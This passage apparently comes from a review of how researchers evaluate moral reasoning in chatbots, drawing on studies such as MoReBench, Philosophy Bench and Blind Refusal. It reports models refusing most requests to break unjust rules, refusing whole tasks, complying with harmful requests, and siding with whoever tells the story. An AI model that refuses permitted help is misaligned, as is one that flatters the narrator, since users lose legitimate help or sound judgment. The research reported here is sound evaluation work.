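Haas, May and their co-authors propose such tests in their *Nature* paper. According to UAB Reporter, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. The two are hard to tell apart because of what Haas and her co-authors call the facsimile problem. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) summarise it in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments underneath.

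Models can easily imitate reasoning about familiar dilemmas, because their training data includes both the dilemmas and commentary on them. Haas and her co-authors therefore want unfamiliar cases with details that researchers can swap. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model's answer should change with that detail, but not with whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. Researchers should also ask the same question in several formats, since models have given opposite answers to one question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple-choice.

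In the permit case, a researcher could change whether complaints get a reply or, separately, the weather on the day of the application. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a prompt that produces changes like the one to the weather. It tells a model to alter exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the time of day, and to leave relationships, intentions and outcomes alone. The prompt also tells the model to change no more than 10% of the text, but people still need to check the results.

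Whether a detail is relevant can depend on the style of reasoning. For example, a liberal philosophical answer can reasonably ignore whether complaints succeed. If a model gives the same verdict when the complaints office no longer works, that is evidence against calling its reasoning diagnostic, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is bad.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent detects a leak at an industrial site. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. The researchers wrote five paraphrases that kept every relevant fact and combined them with five levels of harm, from a contained leak to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Each model faced each combination 100 times.

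Libert and colleagues set four conditions, including that a model's choices stay much the same under paraphrase and shift in one direction as the harm grows. They don't assume that intervening is right. No model met their standard in all three jobs. Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, and doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. A style label based on one wording would be a poor guide to what such a model does next. But the study recorded only choices, so its results don't show whether the reasons changed as well.

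*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* reports more optimistic results. Kilov and colleagues asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. The number of features listed often changed, but the content stayed similar. The researchers measured this similarity with embeddings, which can miss a negation or a change of emphasis. Listing a relevant feature is also easier than giving it the right weight in a decision. The two studies are compatible because a model could name the same considerations every time and still choose differently.

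### Scoring the reasons instead of naming their style

A style label doesn't show whether the reasoning is good. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues measure the quality of reasoning with 23,018 criteria, which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed every list. The criteria cover five dimensions: identifying what matters, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations against each other, giving useful guidance and avoiding harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important).

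An invented example for the permit case could have three criteria:

- +3: The answer points out that the complaints office offers a lawful alternative.
- +2: The answer considers the income the applicant loses while she waits.
- −3: The answer recommends paying without mentioning the legal risk.

An answer that mentions the complaints office, ignores the lost income and doesn't recommend paying earns 6 of the 8 points, or 75 out of 100. A liberal philosophical answer could score higher or lower than a diagnostic one, depending on what it covers.

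Chiu and colleagues used an LLM judge to apply the criteria to the reasoning traces of 14 models on 500 of the scenarios. They first compared the judge with human experts on answers from three models, and its F1 score was at least 0.76 for each model and each type of scenario. The traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, which doesn't match the average in its table.) Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied the smallest share of the weighing criteria, at 27%, and Qwen3-235B the largest, at 65%.

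These scores can reveal when a style label makes reasoning look better than it is. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it should give a balanced analysis using several ethical frameworks, but it did not apply them. A coder looking for frameworks might still label the style pluralistic. Under the expert criteria, the trace would earn little credit for announcing an analysis.

The criteria also don't seem to favour one verdict over another. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets averaged nearly the same score, 0.53 and 0.55. With only 30 cases, a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

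For another 150 scenarios, Chiu and colleagues told the models which of five ethical theories to use. The average score was 65.9% for Kantian deontology, 64.8% for utilitarianism, 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism. The fifth theory was contractualism. So models can argue from several theories on request, with varying success. A deontological label on one answer shows which argument the model gave that time, and a different prompt might have produced a different argument.

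*MoReBench* scores are limited evidence of how a model reasoned. Longer traces have more chances to satisfy a criterion, which may be why the smallest model scored highest in some model families. Some companies release only summaries of their models' traces. Scores for traces and final answers were weakly correlated (r = 0.21). The correlation was stronger after a correction for length, but still not significant (r = 0.47, p = 0.08). The judge checks only what the text contains, so even a trace that satisfies every criterion isn't proof that the trace affected the verdict.

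Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to judge reasons more often, partly because many moral questions have no single correct verdict. In their view, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They also want the stated reasons to be the ones that actually led to the agent's decision. They argue that a justification is useful to others only if the agent would treat the same considerations as binding in similar cases.

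This suggests a test that needs no access to a model's internals. If a model rejects the permit fee and cites every applicant's equal right to a hearing, the researcher can ask it whether a patient may pay a clerk to move up a hospital waiting list. If the model approves the payment but can't give a relevant difference between the two cases, equal rights probably didn't determine its first answer.

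### Consistency and the user's framing

A model can become more consistent without judging any better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, using 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature. They used a logic program to check that the two duties in each dilemma could not both be fulfilled. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the ones it preferred earned a higher reward.

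After training, the model used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" less often, and the change was similar under all five frameworks. A coder who treated "must" as a sign of deontology would have concluded that the model had become more Kantian. But when the researchers told the model to argue as a Kantian, its use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000.

They then tested the model on questions from outside the training set:

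| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options. But in 44% of the personal conflicts, it still sided with whichever person told the story. A user could get a favourable verdict in these conflicts just by being the one to tell the story, without having to argue. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may accept the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one.

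Putting four chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt made it even more consistent. Its verdict then changed with the order of the options in only 2.1% of cases, and it sided with the narrator less often (26.8%). However, it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, so improvement on one test did not predict results on another.

The model scored its own answers for whether they accepted a framing, but a larger model's ratings of the same answers also showed more acceptance after training. The experiment used one small model and trained each version once, so these effects may differ in size in commercial chatbots. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have a stable style and stable verdicts on reordered questions while its judgment depends on who is asking.

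### Checks on a style label

A label can fail one of these checks and still be correct, since an answer may contain two reasons that are each sufficient. The researcher should run each check on many answers and compare the results with those for answers with other labels.

| What the label is meant to show | Check | Result that counts against the label |
|---|---|---|
| What the text contains | People code the answers without knowing which model wrote them. | They often choose a different category. |
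| What the model will decide | Change a fact on which the stated reason depends. | Verdicts change no more than they do under other labels. |
| What the model will decide | Paraphrase the case or change an irrelevant detail. | Verdicts change as much as they do after a relevant change. |
| What the model will decide | Apply the stated reason to a similar case. | The model drops the reason and can't identify a relevant difference. |
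| What the model will decide | Have the other person in the conflict tell the story. | The model keeps its style but sides with the new narrator. |
| How the model reached its verdict | Reverse the deciding fact in the reasoning trace and let the model continue. | The verdict stays the same, and no other reason in the trace supports it. |

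## Comparing deployed chatbots

Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok often give similar explanations when they reason about moral questions, but they differ a good deal in what they agree to do for a user. Versions of the same chatbot also differ, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

### Duty and outcomes in everyday tasks

Philosophy Bench, created by Benedict Brady, puts models in 100 everyday situations where a user wants something ethically doubtful. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor tries to enrol a minor in a cancer study by bypassing the protocol. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reported the results in May 2026. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decided by majority vote whether each response leaned towards duties or outcomes. The four families came out quite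 differently:

- Claude models from version 4.5 onwards were the most duty-based. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle. Claude differed most from the other models on honesty, where it tended to refuse the whole task.
- Grok 4.2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the most outcome-based. It carried out requests that other models refused, with little reflection on whether they were right.
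- The GPT-5 family made the fewest outright mistakes (12.8%) but used little moral language and relied heavily on what the user wanted.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its leaning most when the system prompt told it to reason from duties or from outcomes.

The 24% is a rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval would be about ±8 percentage points if all 100 scenarios included such a request, and about ±12 if only half did.

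All three judges belong to model families in the test, which may bias them, and Grok is the only one of the four families without a judge. Majority voting limits the effect of any one judge's bias. If the other two judges agree on 85% of responses, a biased Claude judge could change the result on at most 15%. But voting doesn't help against a bias that all three share, such as treating any refusal as principled.

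System prompts that promoted duty made models much more sceptical of arguments from outcomes, while prompts that promoted outcomes had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. The asymmetry was reversed in the trolley problems that Ding and colleagues used, where naming utilitarianism changed the verdicts far more than naming deontology did. The studies used different models and different tasks. A system prompt about ethics may make a model more likely to detect a problem with an office request, whichever theory the prompt names. Gemini, for example, refused more often after any kind of moral instruction. If the judges treated refusals as duty-based, the additional refusals would have hidden part of the effect of a consequentialist prompt.

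### A refusal is not an argument from duty

Suppose the woman in the permit case asks a chatbot to write a message offering the official the unofficial fee. It could respond in any of these ways (the responses are invented):

| Response | Conduct | Style of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't write this. Paying would wrong the applicants who wait their turn." | Refuses | Liberal philosophical |
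| "I won't write this. The fee isn't in the published schedule." | Refuses | Rules and procedure |
| "I won't write this. Complaints succeed within three weeks, so you can get the permit without paying." | Refuses | Institutionally diagnostic |
| "I can't help with that." | Refuses | No codable reason |
| "Here is your message." | Complies | No codable reason |

A researcher who equated refusal with deontology would label the first four responses deontological, even though the third depends on how well an office works and the fourth contains no argument.

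Compliance is just as ambiguous. A consequentialist would compare the applicant's gain with the harm to everyone else before writing the message. If Grok 4.2 carried out requests with little reflection, "obedient", as The Decoder also calls it, describes it better than "outcome-based". The GPT-5 family's reliance on user preferences is also hard to classify. It could come from respect for the user's autonomy, which is a liberal philosophical reason, or from a habit of following instructions.

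The Philosophy Bench results therefore describe models' conduct more reliably than their reasoning style. To classify style from these results, a coder would have to read the reasons in each response and record any refusal separately, as the specimen codebook does.

### When a rule doesn't deserve obedience

Refusals are more informative if some of the rules in a test are good and others are bad. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, had Gemini 3 Pro Preview write 1,290 requests from users who want help breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule is just, comes from a legitimate authority and applies properly. In the others, there is a reason not to follow it:

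- The authority has no standing, for example because it is acting outside its jurisdiction.
- The content of the rule is bad. It may be arbitrary or obsolete, or put an unfair burden on some people.
- Officials apply a reasonable rule unfairly, for instance by enforcing it selectively or allowing no appeal.
- The rule is sound, but this user has a compelling reason for an exception, such as an emergency.

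The authorities include governments, employers, landlords, families and clubs. LLM judges removed cases where a moderate, impartial observer might defend the rule. They also removed cases where the user's method, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. People then reviewed the dataset.

Pattison and colleagues collected responses from 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. A GPT-5.4 judge, without being told which model wrote each response, recorded whether the model helped and whether it recognised the reasons against the rule. Models refused 75.4% of the requests in which the rule did not deserve obedience, and engaged with the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases. If both figures cover the same responses, at least 32.9% of responses engaged with those reasons and still refused, because only 24.6% did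 not refuse.

A chatbot may write that the complaints office never replies and that applicants have no other remedy, and then decline to help. Its response contains a diagnosis of the office, but its decision doesn't depend on that diagnosis. A coder who looked only for comments about how the office works would wrongly label the reasoning institutionally diagnostic.

To test whether a chatbot distinguishes good rules from bad ones, a researcher should subtract its refusal rate for requests to break bad rules from its refusal rate for requests to break good ones. The overall refusal rate can't show this difference. In an invented example, one chatbot refuses 95% of requests to break good rules and 90% of requests to break bad ones, a difference of 5 points. A second refuses 15% and 10%, so it has the same difference although it is far more permissive. A third refuses 90% and 50%, a difference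 of 40 points.

Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* compares the main model families. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule was defensible. Grok was equally undiscriminating, helping with harmless requests but also with many obviously harmful ones. Claude and Gemini made noticeably better distinctions, though they too refused many reasonable requests.

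A chatbot that followed rules for their own sake would refuse about equally often whether the rules were good or bad, and Claude 4.6 did not. The label "duty-based" may therefore describe how often Claude refuses in Philosophy Bench but not explain when it refuses.

The two results for GPT seem harder to reconcile. The GPT-5 family relied on users' preferences in Philosophy Bench, but GPT-5.4 refused most users in *Blind Refusal*. The models may defer to whoever appears to be in charge. In the Philosophy Bench examples, the user is an executive or a doctor, while in *Blind Refusal* the user wants to get around someone else's authority. Presenting the same request as coming from a manager and then from a subordinate would test this.

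One possible defense of the refusals is that a chatbot has only the user's side of the story. If a user says that a landlord's rule is unfair, the chatbot cannot get the landlord's account. Pattison and colleagues' screening ensures that the rule is clearly bad if the story is true, but not that a chatbot should accept the story. This defense has some force where a false story could lead to harm. It is weaker for trivial rules, and it does not explain why a model would refuse at the same rate whatever the user says.

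The LLMs used to build and score the test could also have introduced error. Gemini wrote the cases, which might have made them easier for Gemini to interpret, and GPT-5.4 judged responses from its own family. Pattison and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results when used as the judge in preliminary testing.

### Similar reasons, different conduct

Neuman, Coleman and Shah, by contrast, found that the ethical reasoning of the eight models they studied largely converged. It was rationalist, leaned towards consequences, prioritised reducing harm and treating people fairly, and resembled a graduate-level discussion of moral philosophy. Other studies also found little variety. Nearly all of the 13 models in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* scored at the top of Kohlberg's scale. Powdthavee's judges coded 74% of answers about institutions as liberal philosophical, though they agreed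 with each other too little for that figure to be precise. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues report that models favour particular textbook theories, such as Bentham's utilitarianism and Kantian deontology.

The models' similar reasoning is compatible with their different conduct because the researchers gave them different tasks. In the eight-model study, the chatbots discussed classic dilemmas and explained their own logic. Nobody needed them to act, and users lost nothing if an answer covered every consideration. In Philosophy Bench, the chatbot had to do what the user wanted or refuse.

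Two chatbots could both say that the permit fee is unfair to other applicants and weakens public trust. If the applicant then asked for the message to the official, one might write it and the other might refuse. Their explanations would get the same style label, even though only one chatbot helped the applicant.

Lazar's terms for this difference are analytical normative competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical normative competence, the disposition to act on them. Chatbots that learned from much of the same text could have similar analytical abilities but differ in how willing they are to act on reasons because of each company's later training. This is plausible, but neither the eight-model study nor Philosophy Bench tests it directly.

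The task also affects how much moral language a chatbot uses. GPT-5 gave a moral principle for its verdict on the Heinz dilemma, but the GPT-5 family mostly avoided moral language in Philosophy Bench. A chatbot will usually give an ethical explanation when a researcher asks for one, but that explanation may not resemble what the same model writes when helping a sales executive.

Some of the contrast could also reflect changes between model versions, since the eight-model study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, while Philosophy Bench tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. A researcher could separate the effect of the task from that of the version by asking the same versions both "Should she pay?" and "Will you write the message?" about the same case.

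### Ranking ready-made reasons

*Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots* (Han and Chua, 2026) gave chatbots reasons to rank instead of asking them to write their own. It used the second version of the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's stages. The test has five stories, including one about a father who considers stealing food from a rich man's warehouse and one about a doctor deciding whether to give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller. After each story, the chatbot chose an action, rated 12 considerations from 1 to 5 and ranked the four most important.

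The test produces a score for personal interest (Stages 2 and 3), one for maintaining norms (Stage 4) and one for postconventional reasons (Stages 5 and 6). A fourth score, N2, combines a preference for postconventional reasons with a rejection of personal-interest ones. Four chatbots each took the whole test ten times in the last week of August 2025. Their average scores were:

| Chatbot | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | Postconventional | N2 |
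|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

The first three scores add up to 100 for each chatbot, so they show which kind of reason it prefers over the others. All four chatbots clearly favoured postconventional reasons in every run.

The chatbot's version mattered more than the company that made it. Claude's postconventional score fell by 5.4 points from version 4 to 4.1, and ChatGPT's rose by 4.4 from 4o to 5. Claude 4 and ChatGPT 5 scored less than a point apart. Comparing only Claude 4.1 with ChatGPT 5 might suggest that ChatGPT reasons at a higher level, while comparing Claude 4 with ChatGPT 4o would suggest the opposite.

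Han and Chua's text wrongly describes ChatGPT 5's personal interest score as significantly higher than those of both Claude models, when its average was the lowest of the four models.

They also call Claude 4 the most consistent chatbot, based on each score's standard deviation divided by its average. This ratio makes a score look less consistent when its average is low. ChatGPT 5's personal-interest scores varied by almost the same number of points as Claude 4's (standard deviations of 1.30 and 1.14), but the ratios were 8.8% and 5.5%, mostly because ChatGPT 5's average was lower. On the postconventional score, Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 5 were slightly more consistent than Claude 4.

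The ten runs show how repeatable the answers are on five stories, but a sixth story might produce a different ranking of the chatbots. The test also measures only which reasons a model selects from a list, so a chatbot could consistently select "due process" but never raise it unprompted in an answer about a permit office.

### Liberal politics and liberal philosophy

Chatbots rank moral concerns similarly to political liberals. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Perplexity's Sonar Large, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and a Mistral model. All seven ranked Care first and Fairness second among the five moral foundations.

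The rest of the ranking partly depends on the definitions in the prompt. GPT-4o, Llama, Perplexity and Gemini ranked Purity third, which is surprisingly high for a foundation associated with conservatives. The prompt's definition linked Purity to self-discipline and self-improvement, and GPT-4o's explanation mentioned "self-regulation". A definition limited to disgust and contamination might have produced a lower rank.

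The models also completed a dozen measures of political ideology and estimated how a typical politically active American adult would answer. GPT-4o and Perplexity were furthest to the left of their own estimates. Claude and DeepSeek leaned moderately left, Mistral and Llama leaned slightly left, and Gemini had no measurable lean. On a ten-item Pew Research Center index that offers a liberal and a conservative response to each item, GPT-4o chose the liberal response every time and Perplexity chose it nine times, while Llama's liberal and conservative choices balanced out.

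Using a model's own estimate of the public as the baseline could distort the comparison, because a model whose estimate was unusually conservative would look more liberal than it is. Neuman and colleagues found, however, that GPT-4o and Perplexity gave more liberal estimates than the other models did. Using the midpoint of each scale as the baseline instead gave almost the same results.

None of this shows that a chatbot uses the liberal philosophical style. The liberal response to an item about immigration is a verdict, and a model could defend it with rights, economic effects or evidence that the visa system doesn't work, the last of which would be institutionally diagnostic. Conversely, Gemini 2.5 Flash could have no political lean and still argue from general principles in nearly every answer. Neuman and colleagues warn against calling the lean "bias", which suggests prejudice when the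 models may just prioritize different principles.

### Religious reasons

Researchers who label only the reasons given in an answer can miss kinds of reasons that are usually absent. Scholars from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities looked for religious reasons. According to Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism*, they built the AllFaith Benchmark from hundreds of real ethical questions from ChatGPT conversations and members of faith communities. They tested 14 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and surveyed 1,125 Americans about what an AI system should say.

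Many of the Americans surveyed expected religious viewpoints in answers to ethical questions, but most models rarely included them. This matches the secular, academic style reported in the eight-model study. Whether leaving out religious viewpoints is a fault depends on the user. Someone who asks about forgiving a parent may want the teaching of their faith, or may have left that faith and not want it. The survey doesn't show what users in other countries expect.

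The consortium separately asked the models for guidance about joining or leaving a religion. The models responded favourably to agnosticism in 70% of cases, to the Baha'i faith in 63% and to Catholicism in 61%, but to Sunni Islam in 32% and to Jehovah's Witnesses in only 3.1%. Claude models were among the least biased. Grok favoured Catholic and Protestant traditions and was especially negative about Jehovah's Witnesses, Hindus and Baha'is, so the high average for the Baha'i faith does not hold for every chatbot. These figures measure which religions a model encourages people to adopt, not whether it uses religious reasons to answer a question about bribery.

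Chatbots can reason from a religious tradition when a user asks them to. In *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, Graham and Noble (2026) tested 46 models for the French-language evangelical organisation Évangile21. Scores on ethics changed significantly when the prompt included "according to Christianity". Without such a phrase, the models usually set out several views, which Graham and Noble consider unhelpful. Their standard includes fidelity to Christian theology, so a low score can mean that an answer was neutral rather than badly argued.

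The example codebook for the permit case would handle these answers poorly. "Her faith forbids bribery" appeals to a rule, but the rule is not a statute or an office procedure. A researcher who expects such answers should add a category for religious teaching and report it even if no answers fall into it.

### Newer models and repeated questions

Some systems newer than these chatbots produce no text to classify. *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) put many versions of the trolley problem to 14 "decision models", including GPT-6 Luna and a fast, cheap model called Jev. A decision model outputs only a choice and a probability for each option. A researcher cannot classify its reasoning style, because an 80% probability of pulling the lever is compatible with any argument for pulling it.

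The probabilities could still help with one check on a label. If the probability of "pay the fee" rose from 10% to 55% when the complaints office stopped replying, the choice would depend on how the office performs, or at least on the words that describe it. That would be evidence of diagnostic conduct, but it wouldn't identify the model's reasons.

Researchers need to ask chatbots a forced-choice question more than once before comparing their answers. In The Stochastic Parrot's *I Asked 25 Models Their Ethics, Then Asked the Same Question* (2026), 22 models answered 12 forced-choice ethical questions. Near-unanimous answers stayed the same when the letters of the options changed. The answers that looked weakest after one run were the least stable when the question was repeated. The site is machine-run, so this is weak evidence. But chatbots can differ only on questions where they are not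 unanimous, and if those answers are also the least stable, a difference seen once may be due to chance.

To compare Claude models in real use, Anthropic researchers sorted the 3,307 values from their earlier study of Claude conversations into 339 groups and arranged the most prominent along axes, such as warmth to rigour. They then sampled 309,815 conversations, with equal numbers from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and from each of the 20 most common languages. Equal sampling prevents a model from seeming different only because more of its users speak a particular language. But people may choose Opus for harder or more personal tasks, and the method records the values a model expresses rather than its reasoning, so it cannot replace a test with identical questions.

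### What developers' documents can explain

Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec to describe how they want their models to behave. So far, the evidence shows mainly that some of the chatbots' behaviour matches these documents, and it does little to show that the documents caused the chatbots' styles.

Honesty is the clearest match between Claude's constitution and its behaviour. As The Decoder notes, the constitution states that Claude's standards of honesty should be "substantially higher" than those in typical human ethics, and honesty is where Claude differed most from other models in Philosophy Bench. The causal link is an inference, since other parts of Claude's training could have the same effect. The honesty passage also doesn't explain why a model would refuse to release customer data or to help a doctor bypass a protocol, since neither necessarily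 requires a lie.

Lazar argues that the GPT models' indiscriminate refusals probably come from OpenAI's Model Spec, which he interprets as telling models to defer to authority. The refusals are an experimental result, but this explanation is his interpretation, and he reports no test of a model trained without the document. Gemini's results complicate the broader argument that explicit training in moral reasoning produces better judgment about rules. Gemini did about as well as Claude in *Blind Refusal*, although Lazar thinks Google's approach, which is unpublished, focuses less on such reasoning than Anthropic's does.

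The evidence about political lean is a little better, because Neuman and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with fine-tuned versions of the same models. Fine-tuning generally increased the liberal lean, so the original training text is unlikely to explain all of it. They also suggest that human raters reward inclusive answers, that companies avoid controversy, and that academic ethics favours universal principles. But fine-tuning includes many changes at once, and the comparison does not show how much each of these possible causes contributes.

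Neuman and colleagues draw some of their evidence from the models' own explanations of their answers, though they acknowledge that models have a limited ability to describe their own reasoning. GPT-4o, for instance, attributed its answers to human feedback that reflects "democratic norms". A model can learn such an explanation from articles about AI, and it has no record of its own training.

Han and Chua suggest that frequent alignment adjustments lowered Claude 4.1's postconventional score and that a better architecture and more training data raised ChatGPT 5's. They tested neither explanation, and because they observed only the chatbots' answers, they could not separate the effects of different changes between versions.

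A direct test would require two copies of the same model, one trained with the honesty passage and one without. Only the developers of Claude or ChatGPT could do this for their models. An outside researcher could add the passage to an open model's system prompt, but that would only show whether the text can produce the behaviour, not whether it did so in Claude. Researchers could also compare versions from before and after a revision of the document, although companies usually change other things at the same time.

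### The findings side by side

| Model and date | Task | Style found | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | Ethically doubtful requests in Philosophy Bench | Most duty-based, with its family, especially on honesty | Majority vote of three LLM judges, reported by The Decoder | A refusal may contain no argument from duty |
| Grok 4.2, May 2026 | Same | Most outcome-based | Same | May be obedience, with no weighing of outcomes |
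| GPT-5 family, May 2026 | Same | Little moral language, reliance on user preferences | Same | User preferences fit neither theory clearly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May 2026 | Same | Most easily steered | Same, with moral instructions in the system prompt | Any moral instruction raised refusals |
| Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4, April 2026 | Requests to break good and bad rules | Claude and Gemini distinguish them better than GPT and Grok | GPT-5.4 judge, in the study by Pattison and colleagues | The chatbot cannot check the user's story |
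| Eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Explaining answers to classic dilemmas | Convergent, academic, attentive to harm and fairness | Comparison with three ethical typologies, by Neuman, Coleman and Shah | Explanations may not match conduct |
| Claude 4 and 4.1, ChatGPT 4o and 5, August 2025 | Ranking ready-made reasons | Postconventional | Defining Issues Test, run ten times by Han and Chua | Only five stories, and the models write no reasons |
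| Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 | Ranking moral foundations and answering political scales | Care and Fairness first; a liberal lean in all but Gemini | Questionnaires and self-explanations, used by Neuman and colleagues | Political positions do not reveal a style of argument |
| 14 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | Real ethical questions | Religious perspectives are rare | AllFaith Benchmark and a US survey, reported by Christianity Daily | Users differ in whether they want religious reasons |
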